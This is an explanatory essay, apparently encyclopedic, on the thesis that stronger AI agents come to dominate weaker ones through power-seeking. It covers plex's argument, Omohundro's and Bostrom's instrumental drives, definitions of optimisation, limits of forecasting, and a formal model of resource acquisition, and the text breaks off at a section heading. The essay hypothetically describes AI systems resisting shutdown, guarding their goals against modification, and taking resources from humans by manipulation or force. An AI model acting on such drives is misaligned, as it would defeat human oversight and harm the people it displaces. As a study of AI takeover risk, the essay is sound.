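# Convergent goal-directedness in AI agents: why stronger agents may come to dominate weaker ones

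## The argument in outline and where it came from

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers and users intend. Some alignment researchers hold that when agents of unequal ability share a world, the most capable will tend to end up in control of it, almost regardless of what any of them wants. An agent acts to bring about a future it prefers, and most futures are easier to reach from a position of strength. An agent with some strength therefore has a reason to use part of it to gain more, which leaves it better placed to do the same again. These researchers have in mind AI systems far more capable than people, but the same reasoning has a longer history in writing about evolution and markets.

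Saving is an everyday example. A household that invests part of its income can earn a return, which raises next year's income and lets it save more. Whether it wants to buy a house, retire early or eventually give everything away, the sensible plan for the first ten years is much the same. However, if two savers both reinvest everything at 5 per cent, the richer one pulls further ahead in pounds, but the ratio between their fortunes stays the same. For the richer saver to end up with nearly all the money, wealth must also bring an advantage such as a better rate of return or the means to take what the other has.

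### The terms

In this debate, an *agent* is anything that chooses actions by their predicted effects to bring about states it prefers. Its *foresight* is how far ahead and how accurately it can predict those effects. A *final goal* is something the agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. *Power* is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever the agent's goals; money, computing capacity, knowledge and reliable allies all add to it. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals share many instrumental goals, including power.

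A *consequentialist agent* chooses its actions by their predicted consequences. The term describes how an agent reasons, not its ethics, so a burglar who watches a house for a week before choosing a night is a consequentialist agent. People often infer that a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, would improve its own mind if it could. *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, points out that this inference holds only if the AI can predict what improving itself would lead to. *Convergent consequentialism* is the stronger claim that powerful systems tend to become consequentialist agents with long horizons, whatever they started as.

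The remaining terms describe populations. A *mixed population* consists of agents of unequal capability acting in the same environment. A world is *multipolar* if it holds several independent powerful agents. *Dominance* means that the share of total power held by one agent, or one kind of agent, approaches 100%. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) defines a *singleton* as a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. A singleton need not be one mind. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, and a shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement.

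Dominance and a singleton can each exist without the other, though they are easy to confuse. If a thousand rival AI systems displaced everyone else, the world would be multipolar, but one kind of agent would dominate it. A world government that guaranteed every citizen a livelihood would be a singleton in which the weak were safe.

### The argument as plex put it

The alignment researcher who writes as plex gave the argument its current form in 2025, in the comments on "Plurality and 6pack.care", an essay by Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. The essay proposed a world of many *bounded agents*, AI systems that their designers limit in scope, resources or lifetime, each looking after one community. In reply, plex wrote that this idea has looked hopeful to many people over the field's history, but that the dynamics of such a world look deeply unstable on closer examination, and briefly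 gave five reasons.

According to plex, powerful systems end up as long-range consequentialists unless there are strong guarantees that an AI and all its successors will stay bounded. Patterns that seek power tend to acquire it. Once AI systems improve AI systems, the gap between them and humans grows until people can no longer meaningfully steer and become easy to manipulate. Several independent AIs might agree to merge their values, which plex calls a value handshake. This bargain benefits the AIs, but humans have little to offer in it. Rules will also fail at high levels of power, because a system blocked from one route takes the nearest open one.

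These reasons do not form a single chain, because the remark about power-seeking patterns describes competition that continues indefinitely, while the value handshake describes competition that ends. Humans lose their influence either way, so plex's worry about humans does not depend much on how the AIs settle things among themselves. What happens to the AIs' values does depend on it, because rivals that merge early may end the competition before it erodes whatever else they cared about.

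In a recorded conversation with Tang about the disagreement on 20 October 2025, plex stated the core of the argument in three steps. Agency means working out how the future could unfold and steering toward preferred states. A stronger agent sees further ahead, so it steers better. The process is also recursive, because the agent "can steer towards states where it's better able to steer". In a mixture of more and less capable agents, plex concluded, the more capable will come to dominate strongly. In a mixture of humans and greatly superhuman systems, plex argued, the humans get crushed out quickly because they lack the agency to steer toward a world in which they keep it.

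That last claim carried a proviso, "without strong principles protecting the humans", and the rest of the conversation shows how much the claim depends on it. Tang brought up the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels in which artificial Minds run starships and seem to enjoy human company. plex considered the Culture a reasonably successful utopia, and also a kind of singleton, because the other Minds would unite to stop any Mind that began to do something repulsive. Without this joint enforcement, Minds that devote fewer resources to looking after humans will, over many time steps, outcompete those that devote more. A rule requiring every ship to carry 100,000 conscious humans would lead to whichever compliant arrangement used the fewest resources.

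Tang accepted much of this, including that a community that spends its resources tending its garden can lose to one that hoards them if nobody can punish the hoarder. The two disagreed about whether anything could be built to prevent this. Tang proposed a layered federation of bounded local stewards.

The post "Pythia", by plex, extends the claim from agents to values. The name, taken from the philosopher Nick Land, refers to an intelligence whose only goal is its own growth. The post argues that more intelligent agents compound their power faster, and that any agent investing less than the maximum in its own power loses to one that invests more, until power-seeking is the only value left. The same pressure acts between the parts of a single mind, so a singleton would not automatically escape it. But plex does not think this outcome is inevitable, because a powerful system might check itself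 for value drift or restore itself from an earlier copy, and so remain for a very long time in a state that is not the most stable one available.

The post defines power as the ability to direct the future toward *preferred* outcomes, which differs from the definition given above. On plex's wording, someone who wants only what would have happened anyway could count as very powerful, even if they could bring about little else. The argument depends on the wider definition above, because its main claim is that power is useful whatever one wants.

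In a 2026 comment, plex named the idea the Convergent Consequentialist Cognition Thesis. The comment responded to a complaint by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that pessimists mistake a vague conceptual argument about incentives, with many hidden assumptions, for a proof. plex believes the thesis but conceded that no well-worked-out proof of the strong version exists and that it is not unreasonable to ask for one. Instead, plex offered a "very pre-formal intuition" that patterns that steer the world toward states where they have more ability to steer tend, over time, to outplay patterns that are worse at long-horizon optimisation, and that other values tend to lose weight when they compete with gaining that ability.

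The comment does add a mechanism, which is that an agent's foresight limits how far it can narrow down the future. This narrowing is measured in bits, each of which halves the range of futures still open. Bits used for beauty, friendship or paperclips can't also be used to gain power, so under competition the agents that remain are those that care about power for its own sake.

This argument is about how agents use limited resources, so its strength depends on how limited those resources are. An agent with a large surplus can use some of it for other things and still stay ahead of a rival with less. Even if resources are scarce, the timing of their use may matter more than the goal behind it.

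"Pythia" describes the convergence on power as proven, though plex later conceded that the nearest existing theorems do not quite prove what the thesis needs. The two statements are consistent because mathematicians can show that power is useful for most goals in certain formal models, but this does not settle which agents win when many seek power at once. When asked whether the conditions that favour consequentialist reasoning are bound to arise, plex did not expect a universal proof of that either, because some civilisations can coordinate, but predicted that these conditions would arise in virtually all civilisations like Earth's.

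### Earlier versions

The argument combines two older lines of thought. The first is about why a single machine with a harmless goal would seek power, and the second is about what competition does to a population whose members differ in how single-mindedly they compete.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) is the standard text on how a single machine would behave, and it opens with a chess-playing robot. Omohundro argued that without special precautions the robot would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, although nobody had given it these aims. He called such tendencies *drives*, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His list includes drives to improve oneself, to protect one's goals from modification, to protect oneself from harm, and to acquire resources and use them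 efficiently. He also expected a system to find ways around internal limits on its self-improvement, which anticipates plex's doubt that bounded agents stay bounded.

Omohundro's later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) deals more fully with rivals. He argued that systems will prefer to acquire resources sooner, because they can use them for longer and because the first to arrive can keep others out. Where others already hold resources, systems will have a motive to get them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". The drive to acquire resources doesn't determine which of these a strong agent would choose. The choice depends on what the agent would lose or risk with each, which is the subject of a fair amount of the later dispute.

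The work on populations is older still, and it is closer to plex than Omohundro's work is. Bostrom argued against the belief that evolution, having produced minds and music, will go on producing things worth having. He imagined a future in which people can become uploads, minds that run as software and can be copied at will. Some uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that do it better, such as one for arithmetic, one for language and eventually one for deciding what to do with their lives. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking lose ground to these more efficient ones. The result might be a rich and intricate society with nobody conscious in it. In a milder variant, the winners remain conscious but do only drab, repetitive work, because play no longer gives them a competitive advantage.

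Bostrom called those who keep consciousness and their hobbies *eudaemonic agents*. Selection favours their competitors, even if the competitors begin as a small minority and most people would rather not live as they do. Selection also acts between countries, so a country that protects its eudaemonic citizens loses to countries that put output first. If it foresees this, it may abandon its protections well before any other country overtakes it. Bostrom concluded that if this is the default course, only a singleton could change it. Twenty-one years later, plex made nearly the same argument to Tang about the Minds, with foresight in place of economic productivity.

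The paper is more guarded than this summary makes it sound. Bostrom said that nobody had strong reason to assume either that the bleak scenarios are the default or that they are not. He also doubted the most important part of the ecological analogy. One expects a less efficient plant to die out when it competes with a more efficient one for the same niche. Unlike plants, advanced agents might make treaties that bind them permanently to an alliance, and some eudaemonic agents might strike a good bargain with the winning side.

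Others soon applied the selection argument to artificial intelligence. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) compares unrestrained AI systems to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of viral RNA that were copied repeatedly in a test tube and lost whatever did not help them to be copied faster. The essay suggests that, if regulation fails, systems with no duty to respect human life and property might similarly outcompete systems built to protect them.

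Nick Land went much further on the blog Xenosystems. Its posts are now collected in a book of the same name, as *Book review Xenosystems* explains. Land rejected the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If the thesis is true, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible. *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's description of the thesis as the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence". He treated Omohundro's drives as values that belong to intelligence itself, and held that an intelligence devoted to improving itself will outcompete one that pursues any other goal.

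Even if self-improvement wins contests, someone could still build a paperclip maximiser. The machine would have a reason to improve itself first, but not to stop wanting paperclips. Land's claim holds up better as a prediction about which minds will survive a long and unrestrained competition. This is how plex uses it, though plex regards the outcome Land welcomed as a catastrophe.

Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) made the same fear familiar to many readers. Moloch is Alexander's name for competition that nobody controls. Whenever competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something valuable, one of them will, and the rest must do the same or lose. His solution resembles Bostrom's. If several rival systems entered a spiral of self-improvement at once, he wrote, "we would be super-doomed", but one system so far ahead that it could permanently suppress all competition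 might also be on humanity's side. Bostrom, Alexander and plex therefore all look for safety in a single order at the top, but they object to one that emerges from unrestrained competition or has the wrong values.

### The six premises

Taken together, these texts yield an argument with six premises. No single author states all of them in this form.

1. **Agents steer, and stronger agents see further.** They predict the results of their actions over longer periods and with fewer errors, and so reach preferred states more often.
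2. **Power helps with most goals.** Whatever an agent wants in the end, it will usually do better with more resources, more knowledge and more freedom to act.
3. **Powerful AI systems will be agents of this kind.** They will plan over long horizons and choose actions by their consequences, even if their designers aimed at something tamer.
4. **A lead in power grows.** The stronger agent uses its advantage to gain power faster than the weaker one does, in proportion to what each already has.
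5. **Competition removes values that cost power.** Agents that spend on anything else fall behind agents that do not.
6. **Nothing else protects the weak.** No law, treaty, balance of forces or concern on the part of the strong keeps weaker agents supplied with what they need.

Different kinds of evidence bear on these premises. Several mathematical theorems address the usefulness of power. The premise that powerful AI systems will plan far ahead is a forecast about engineering and about what companies will pay for, so experiments on trained systems count for and against it. The premise that a lead will grow is a claim about rates, like those economists and ecologists make about firms and species. Whether anything protects weaker agents depends partly on what people decide to build, so an argument that relies on this premise cannot show that the outcome is inevitable.

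The word "stronger" also changes meaning within the argument, referring to foresight in the first premise and to power in the fourth. These usually go together, but a brilliant prisoner has great foresight and very little power, and the reverse is true of a dull heir. "Pythia" distinguishes the two by treating power as the product of resources and the intelligence to use them. An agent with greater foresight will come to own more only if it can turn good predictions into resources at a decent rate, in a world where others hold most of the resources at the start.

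### A modest conclusion and a strong one

Two different conclusions go by the same name. The modest one is that the stronger agents in a mixed population gain share, and the strong one is that the weaker agents lose everything and only power-seeking survives. Bostrom drew the underlying distinction in a short section on two senses of being outcompeted. A kind of agent may run out of resources and die, or it may live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its share of the population and of the world's wealth steadily falls.

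Some arithmetic shows how much these differ. Suppose two groups start with 100 units of wealth each, and one grows by 5 per cent a year and the other by 3. The slower group's share falls from a half to about 13 per cent after a century and to about a third of one per cent after three centuries, which is dominance by the definition above. Yet after the first century the slower group is about nineteen times richer than when it began. Now suppose that the total stays fixed at 200 units, as it roughly would for land or sunlight, and that the shares change as before. The slower group then has about 25 of its original 100 units after a century, and less than one after three centuries.

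The modest conclusion requires little more than the claims that stronger agents steer better, that they have reason to seek power, and that their lead grows. It does not require any value to disappear. The strong conclusion adds that weaker agents lose everything and that only power-seeking survives, and these two claims rest on different premises. The first requires that the strong can take what the weak have, or use up what they depend on, with nothing to stop them. The second requires that competition select against every other value. A common reply is that an agent with other values can postpone them, gather power as fast as anyone, and lose nothing by waiting. If that reply is right, the weak might still lose everything, but to a winner with rich and varied values of its own.

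plex's own wording shifts between the two. The intuition of 2026 speaks of values that tend to lose weight over time, which is close to the modest conclusion, while "Pythia" ends with every person on Earth dead and the planet mined away. For Bostrom even a falling share would be a disaster, because agents that care about nothing worthwhile would use up matter and sunlight that others could have put to better use. He also thought it questionable whether the eudaemonic agents could keep their competitors from seizing their property in the long run. The question that plex pressed on Tang was about survival: what stops humans from losing influence until they can no longer sustain themselves? A falling share does not answer it. People need a certain amount of food, land and breathable air, and whether they keep that amount depends on what the stronger agents want it for, and on what it would cost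 them to take it.

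## What steering means and how far ahead an agent can see

The argument assumes that agents steer and, separately, that stronger agents see further ahead. A thermostat steers a room toward 20 degrees without predicting anything, and weather forecasters predict storms they don't steer. How much foresight helps an agent depends on how prediction and steering are connected. Researchers have offered several accounts of steering, only some of which involve prediction. These accounts treat a thermostat and a chess program differently, which makes the two useful test cases.

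### Hitting a small target

Someone who plays chess against a much stronger opponent can't predict its moves, but can predict that it will win. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, built a measure of steering on predictions of this kind. Rank every possible outcome by how much the agent would like it, then count those at least as good as the one that came about. If they make up a tiny share of all the outcomes, the agent has hit a small target. *Optimisation power* expresses the smallness of the target in bits:

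optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

A van driver with ten deliveries can make them in 3,628,800 different orders. Suppose that only 36 of these, including the one she chooses, give a route at least as short as hers. That is one in 100,800, so her optimisation power is about 16.6 bits. As in plex's account, each additional bit halves the share of orders that do at least as well.

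The calculation requires a list of the agent's preferences, which an observer may have to guess. Any particular string of thirty coin flips is very improbable, so an observer could always claim that some mind wanted the string that came up. Yudkowsky would credit a system with a goal only if doing so shortens the description of its behaviour and no better description leaves the goal out. For example, we can describe a coin as always landing heads without saying that it wants to.

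The thermostat does poorly by that rule, because anyone who knows how the switch works can describe it completely without mentioning a goal. It still scores five bits if it hits the right temperature out of 32 equally likely whole-degree temperatures, but that score depends on what would have happened without it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes a default distribution in its formal set-up, which describes the outcomes expected if the agent did nothing. On a mild day when the room would have been at the target of 20 degrees anyway, the thermostat has contributed almost nothing.

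A chess program scores far higher, though it is unclear whether the program or its programmers should get the credit. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, had to search for good moves again in every game, while its programmers, as Yudkowsky noted, only had to build it once.

Readers who commented on *Measuring Optimization Power* found other awkward cases for its measure. An AI that wants only to stop a coin from landing heads can score about one bit at most, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a vast structure around a star to power a search for any remaining trace. A village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account ends up with more optimisation power than Einstein without becoming any cleverer. A brilliant machine with no connection to the outside world scores zero.

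Yudkowsky defined intelligence as *efficient* optimisation across many domains rather than as raw bits, so his definition can account for the resources an agent used. Bits measure how good an outcome an agent got, but not whether it got there by foresight, wealth or luck. This is a problem for the argument about dominance, because a high score can't show that the agent who saw further did better. Bits also don't measure power as defined earlier, which concerns many possible goals and needs its own formula.

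### Returning to a target after a disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as a physical system that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and continues to do so when disturbed. A building site is an example, because if someone knocks down a wall, the builders put it back up and the house still gets built. Billiard balls in motion are a counterexample, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is another, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after being knocked off course.

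A capped bottle of water is not an optimiser, because nothing brings a water molecule back if it gets out. A careless definition could still include it, since the cap keeps the molecules in a small region of space. A tree is an optimiser because it regrows after losing a branch or even its whole trunk.

By this test, the thermostat, heater and room together are an optimising system. If someone opens a window for ten minutes, the temperature falls and then recovers. Turning the dial changes the target but not the rest of the machinery. Flint called this property *retargetability*.

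Whether the chess program reliably steers a game depends partly on its opponent. It tends to beat a beginner from almost any position, even with one of its pawns taken away, but it has no such tendency against an equally strong program. The same is true of any agent in a mixed population, where many of the disturbances it has to overcome are other agents' plans.

Robustness comes in degrees. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom on its own, but a low barrier will stop it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. But the robot also adds a new weakness, since a tiny change to its memory could disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. The drive Omohundro describes, to protect one's goals from modification, is a response to this kind of weakness.

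The definition doesn't specify which part of an optimising system is the agent. Flint saw this as an advantage, since a tree has no separate part that does the optimising. It makes the definition less suitable for the argument about dominance, which compares agents and so requires a way to draw boundaries between them.

### Letting predictions choose the action

The account closest to plex's own is Scott Garrabrant's, which "Pythia" quotes from *Saving Time* (2021), a post he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an alignment research group. His short definition is "agency is time travel". An agent chooses among possible actions by modeling their consequences, so in this sense the consequence causes the action that came before it.

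Garrabrant explains that an abstract model of the consequences comes before the choice, and the physical consequences come after it, so nothing literally travels backwards in time. The model uses present knowledge and can be wrong. A driver who sets off early to avoid a traffic jam is acting on a prediction, even if the roads turn out to be empty.

The thermostat fails this test because it responds only to the present temperature. With a window open on a freezing night, it keeps the heater on even if the room will never reach 20 degrees. A chess program that searches ahead passes the test. For each move it considers, it works out the opponent's best reply and its own answer to that, then chooses the move that leads to the best position.

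Chess also shows why prediction gets harder when others predict too. In the AXRP podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), the host describes how a player's guess about the opponent's next move influences the player's own move, which then influences the opponent's. A planner's action changes what it was forecasting, so it can't simply make a forecast and then act on it.

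The post *Feedback is central to agency* illustrates the practical difference with self-driving cars. A car on an empty, precisely mapped route could follow a fixed list of turns. On a road with other vehicles, it needs sensors, but like a thermostat it may need only simple rules for responding to them, such as moving left when something comes too close on the right. A more capable car simulates many possible plans for the next few seconds or minutes and carries out the best one. It then faces the same problem as a chess player, because the other drivers react to what it does.

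According to the same post, a planner is not the better design in every respect. As far as anyone knows, a tree does no internal search, yet it is more robust than any machine built so far. It redirects its growth when something blocks the light and shifts its roots when the water moves.

### Acting differently if actions had different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a testable definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy, its rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

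The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row, which can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent. If it chooses left, its chance is 30 per cent. If the experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this, the two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. It would do the same if the probability stayed at 0.9 but the ice began to send it the wrong way three times out of four.

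A further experiment separates final goals from instrumental ones. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting its behaviour to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. In principle, the same test could show whether an AI wants power for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues proved that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent acts optimally in every situation and can respond to each change the experimenter makes. Real systems often make mistakes, so a system that fails to adapt might just not be very good at getting what it wants.

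The thermostat fails this test. If the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, make the room colder, and leave it on. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from a reward, the same way, because the training process adapts but the policy it produces is usually fixed afterwards.

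How a chess program responds to a rule change depends on how it chooses moves. Suppose the player who loses all their pieces now wins. A fixed network that turns positions into moves would keep playing for checkmate until someone retrained it. A program that searches ahead using a list of the rules would start giving its pieces away as soon as someone updated the list.

| What counts as steering | Thermostat | Chess program |
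|---|---|---|
| Hitting a small target | A few bits, but a simpler description needs no goal | Many bits, though its programmers may deserve some of the credit |
| Returning after a disturbance | Yes, together with the heater and the room | Yes, together with the board and a weaker opponent |
| Choosing by predicted consequences | No | Yes, if it searches ahead |
| Adapting when actions have different effects | Only together with its designers | Yes, if it reasons from rules that someone can change; otherwise only together with its training |

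The case for dominance depends on agents that can predict, and that can adapt to new circumstances without being redesigned. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, who extended the causal approach, treat adaptability as a matter of degree. A species may grow thicker fur over thousands of generations, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They place language models near the top of this scale because people can teach them new things in a prompt. They also list other dimensions of agency, such as how many options a system has and how consistently it pursues one goal. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is more consistent than humans but has far fewer options. Which agents count as stronger may therefore depend on which dimension matters in a given contest.

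### How quickly prediction fails

Some systems put a limit on foresight that intelligence can push back only slowly. In a *chaotic* system, small differences between two starting states grow exponentially, and weather is the best-known example. If a forecaster's first measurement is slightly wrong, the error after t days is roughly the initial error multiplied by exp(λt), where λ is the growth rate, called the Lyapunov exponent. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the prediction horizon:

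prediction horizon = (1/λ) × ln (tolerable error ÷ initial error)

Suppose that errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. A forecaster whose initial error is a hundredth of the tolerable error can see about 13.3 days ahead. Instruments ten times as accurate extend this by only 6.6 days, to 19.9. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days, so instruments a million times as accurate as the original ones would add about 40 days.

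However, errors grow at very different rates in different systems. The solar system is chaotic too, but errors in forecasts of its motion take millions of years to build up, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead. Averages can be predictable even when details are not. For example, we can safely say that London will be warmer next July than next January. The formula also assumes that the forecaster already knows how the system works. An agent that discovers an important cause its rivals have overlooked may gain much more than it would from more precise measurements.

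### Barak and Edelman's case against the long-range planner

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman made a similar argument about companies and countries in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). As a planner looks further ahead, events become harder to predict, and good predictions take more skill and data. Eventually the uncertainty becomes so great that even the most sophisticated predictor can't beat simple rules of thumb, which need only modest skill, so extra intelligence brings no advantage.

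Barak and Edelman also expected that humans competing with a long-range AI planner would have AI tools of their own for writing software, designing machines and simulating the effects of decisions, which they thought most people overlooked. They imagined one firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and its human boss could understand the reason and check the result. An AI chief executive would have an advantage only if it could find strategies that no human could follow, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after working through a vast number of possible replies. Barak and Edelman doubted that such strategies would work in a world this unpredictable, or that a sensible board would trust them blindly.

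Barak and Edelman accepted for the sake of argument that someone could build an AI that plans far ahead, and they presented their conclusions as likely but unproven. If they are right, a power-seeking AI would join a world that already contains power-seeking people and organisations, but would not automatically dominate it.

Some of Barak and Edelman's evidence comes from tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and mayors about 0.6. Doctors scored higher, at about 1.2, although the chief executives earned three times as much. They suggest that if exceptional reasoning helped greatly with long-range decisions, one would expect the best reasoners to hold the top jobs.

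But the same figures also show that scores rise with the size of the firm. Chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees had scored only 0.4 above average, and those in the middle group about 0.6. People also become chief executives because of their contacts, temperament and ambition, which an army test doesn't measure well. Above all, the figures only compare people with each other, so they can't show what would happen if one competitor could reason far better than any human.

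Critics of the essay replied that humans gained control over other animals partly by planning further ahead, so the returns to foresight can't always be small. Barak and Edelman attribute most of that control to culture. Humans pass on knowledge much better than chimpanzees do, and Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he had more knowledge to build on, not because he was cleverer. Accumulated knowledge would also help AI systems if they can share what they learn, but that benefit wouldn't come from any one system's foresight.

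A more damaging reply is that contests depend on relative foresight. Ten times the accuracy extends a forecast by only 6.6 days, but a fleet that learns of a storm 6 days before its enemy may win the war. An investor whose forecasts are only slightly better than everyone else's can come out well ahead by making thousands of bets. So although chaos limits how far ahead even the strongest agent can see, its remaining advantage may still matter.

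### How well AI systems forecast real events

Forecasting contests are a more direct test, because nobody knows the answers when the contestants make their predictions. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems and people on the same kinds of question. In its October 2025 results, the best language models did better than the general public but worse than superforecasters, people with a long record of unusually accurate predictions. In September 2026, an AI was reported to have won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus runs on real events.

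The two results make it hard to maintain that AI systems lag well behind people at forecasting human affairs, though winning a single tournament takes some luck. The results don't settle whether AI will see *much* further ahead than the best humans. If human affairs are as chaotic as Barak and Edelman suppose, AI scores should level off not far above those of the best people, but if people are limited mainly by how much they can read and remember, AI systems should keep pulling ahead. Contests can score forecasts only once the outcomes are known, so testing forecasts made decades in advance will take decades.

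METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works. The time horizon therefore doesn't measure how far ahead a model can see, although people sometimes use it that way. A programming task might take a person two days but need almost no foresight, because the programmer can run the code every few minutes and fix whatever fails. Predicting who will win an election next year may take an hour but requires a year of foresight. A long time horizon shows that a system can keep a complicated piece of work on track, which is useful for planning but is a different ability from predicting the distant future.

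### Steering without seeing far

The main reply to the argument from chaos is that an agent rarely has to predict the whole path to its goal, because it can look again and correct its course, as the programmer does by repeatedly running the code. If errors double every two days, an agent that takes a fresh measurement every day lets them grow by only about 41 per cent between measurements. Controlling a system can therefore be much easier than forecasting it. Nobody can say for certain which way a broom balanced on its end will fall, but a person with some practice can keep it upright on their hand.

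Feedback works only if corrections arrive in time. It is of little use to someone who has signed a permanent treaty, or who learns of a rival's attack only after losing. It also helps agents with little foresight, such as the thermostat. When feedback is easy to get, the agent that notices changes soonest and acts on them fastest has the advantage. An AI might well be better than people at both, but these abilities differ from the longer foresight that plex described to Tang.

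An agent can also reduce how much it needs to predict. A farmer who can't forecast rain can dig a reservoir. A traveller who doesn't know how bad the traffic will be can leave an hour early, and a company unsure of next year's sales can keep cash in the bank. Each uses resources to make more possible futures acceptable, so power can partly replace foresight.

This weakens Barak and Edelman's conclusion more than their premise. They assumed that a long-range AI would rely on elaborate strategies that bring benefits only at the end. But an AI could pursue a distant goal by repeatedly gaining a little more money, computing capacity or trust. Each step would bring a measurable benefit, and the AI wouldn't need to foresee exactly how it would use what it gained. Humans with good AI tools can do the same, and if the steps are measurable, rivals may notice them early enough to copy or obstruct them.

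## Why most goals give a reason to gain power

The best way to reach a goal sometimes starts with steps that make no direct progress toward it. Suppose a machine has ten days to make as many paperclips as it can. Each day it can either make one paperclip or build a copy of itself, and every copy has the same choice. If the machine makes a paperclip every day, it ends up with ten. If it and its copies spend the first eight days building copies and the last two making paperclips, they end up with 512.

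This is the recursive step for a single agent, which uses the power it has to gain more. The plan would be the same if the machine wanted staples. But an agent has reason to gain power only if it has time left to use it and its goal needs more power than it already has. On the last day, a new copy would come too late to make anything, and a machine that wanted one paperclip as soon as possible should never build a copy.

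### From a list to a model

Omohundro used this kind of reasoning to reach his list of drives. Bostrom later drew up a similar list, which adds better technology to survival, goal preservation, self-improvement and resources. For example, an agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible can't make any if it no longer exists. If someone reversed its goal, it would make fewer paperclips, so it should resist the change to serve its present goal. Neither list gives power much of a role, as the philosopher Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, but most of the entries are forms of power.

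Because these things would help with many final goals, Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Few critics deny that they would be useful. Most of the later dispute is about whether it follows that agents would probably pursue them.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models the drive to acquire resources mathematically. The model divides a universe into regions, and a single agent decides what to do in each one. Some actions require resources such as energy or machines. The agent's success is the sum of how much it likes the final state of each region. Humans might live in one of the regions, and the agent might not care what happens there.

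The model relies on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*, a plan that may use some resources but returns all of them and at some point yields extra. Solar panels, for example, take energy to build but later produce more than that. If the agent doesn't care about a region, it loses nothing by adding a cheap lunch there to its best plan. If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, every best plan takes resources from that region. If the agent does care about the region, and the region's best and worst states differ in value by c, the agent will still take the region's resources once the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

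Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrated this with a universe made of bits. The agent gains one unit of energy by scrambling an ordered bit, and can use one unit to restore a scrambled bit. It wants ordered bits, but values them more in some regions than in others. Suppose it gives ordered bits a weight of 1 in the human region and 3 in another region. Each time the agent scrambles a bit in the human region and restores one in the other, it loses 1 and gains 3, so it continues until it runs out of bits to scramble or restore.

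They meant this partly as an answer to people who expected powerful machines to leave humanity alone because resources are abundant. Others had argued that machines would behave well because trade and cooperation are also useful for most goals. In the model, an agent trades only when trade brings in more resources than taking them by force.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) finds little here to worry about. He considers it unsurprising that a machine indifferent to humans would treat them badly, just as he cares nothing for coffee beans and grinds them every morning. The agent's designers also choose the weights in the bit universe. If they gave the human region a weight of 3 and the other region a weight of 1, the agent would move energy *into* the human region. They could also make the agent averse to risk, or have it discount any act that people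 would probably judge catastrophic.

A large weight isn't enough to make people safe. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already replied that the agent would still rearrange the human region to suit its own preferences, and would probably get human preferences wrong because they are so complicated. Thorstad is right that this reply doesn't follow from their theorems. But the theorems do show that people in this model are safe only if the agent values what humans value about their region, and values it more than what it could gain by using the resources elsewhere. The model also makes taking resources unusually easy, because extra resources never harm the agent and nobody in the human region can fight back.

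### Counting the options

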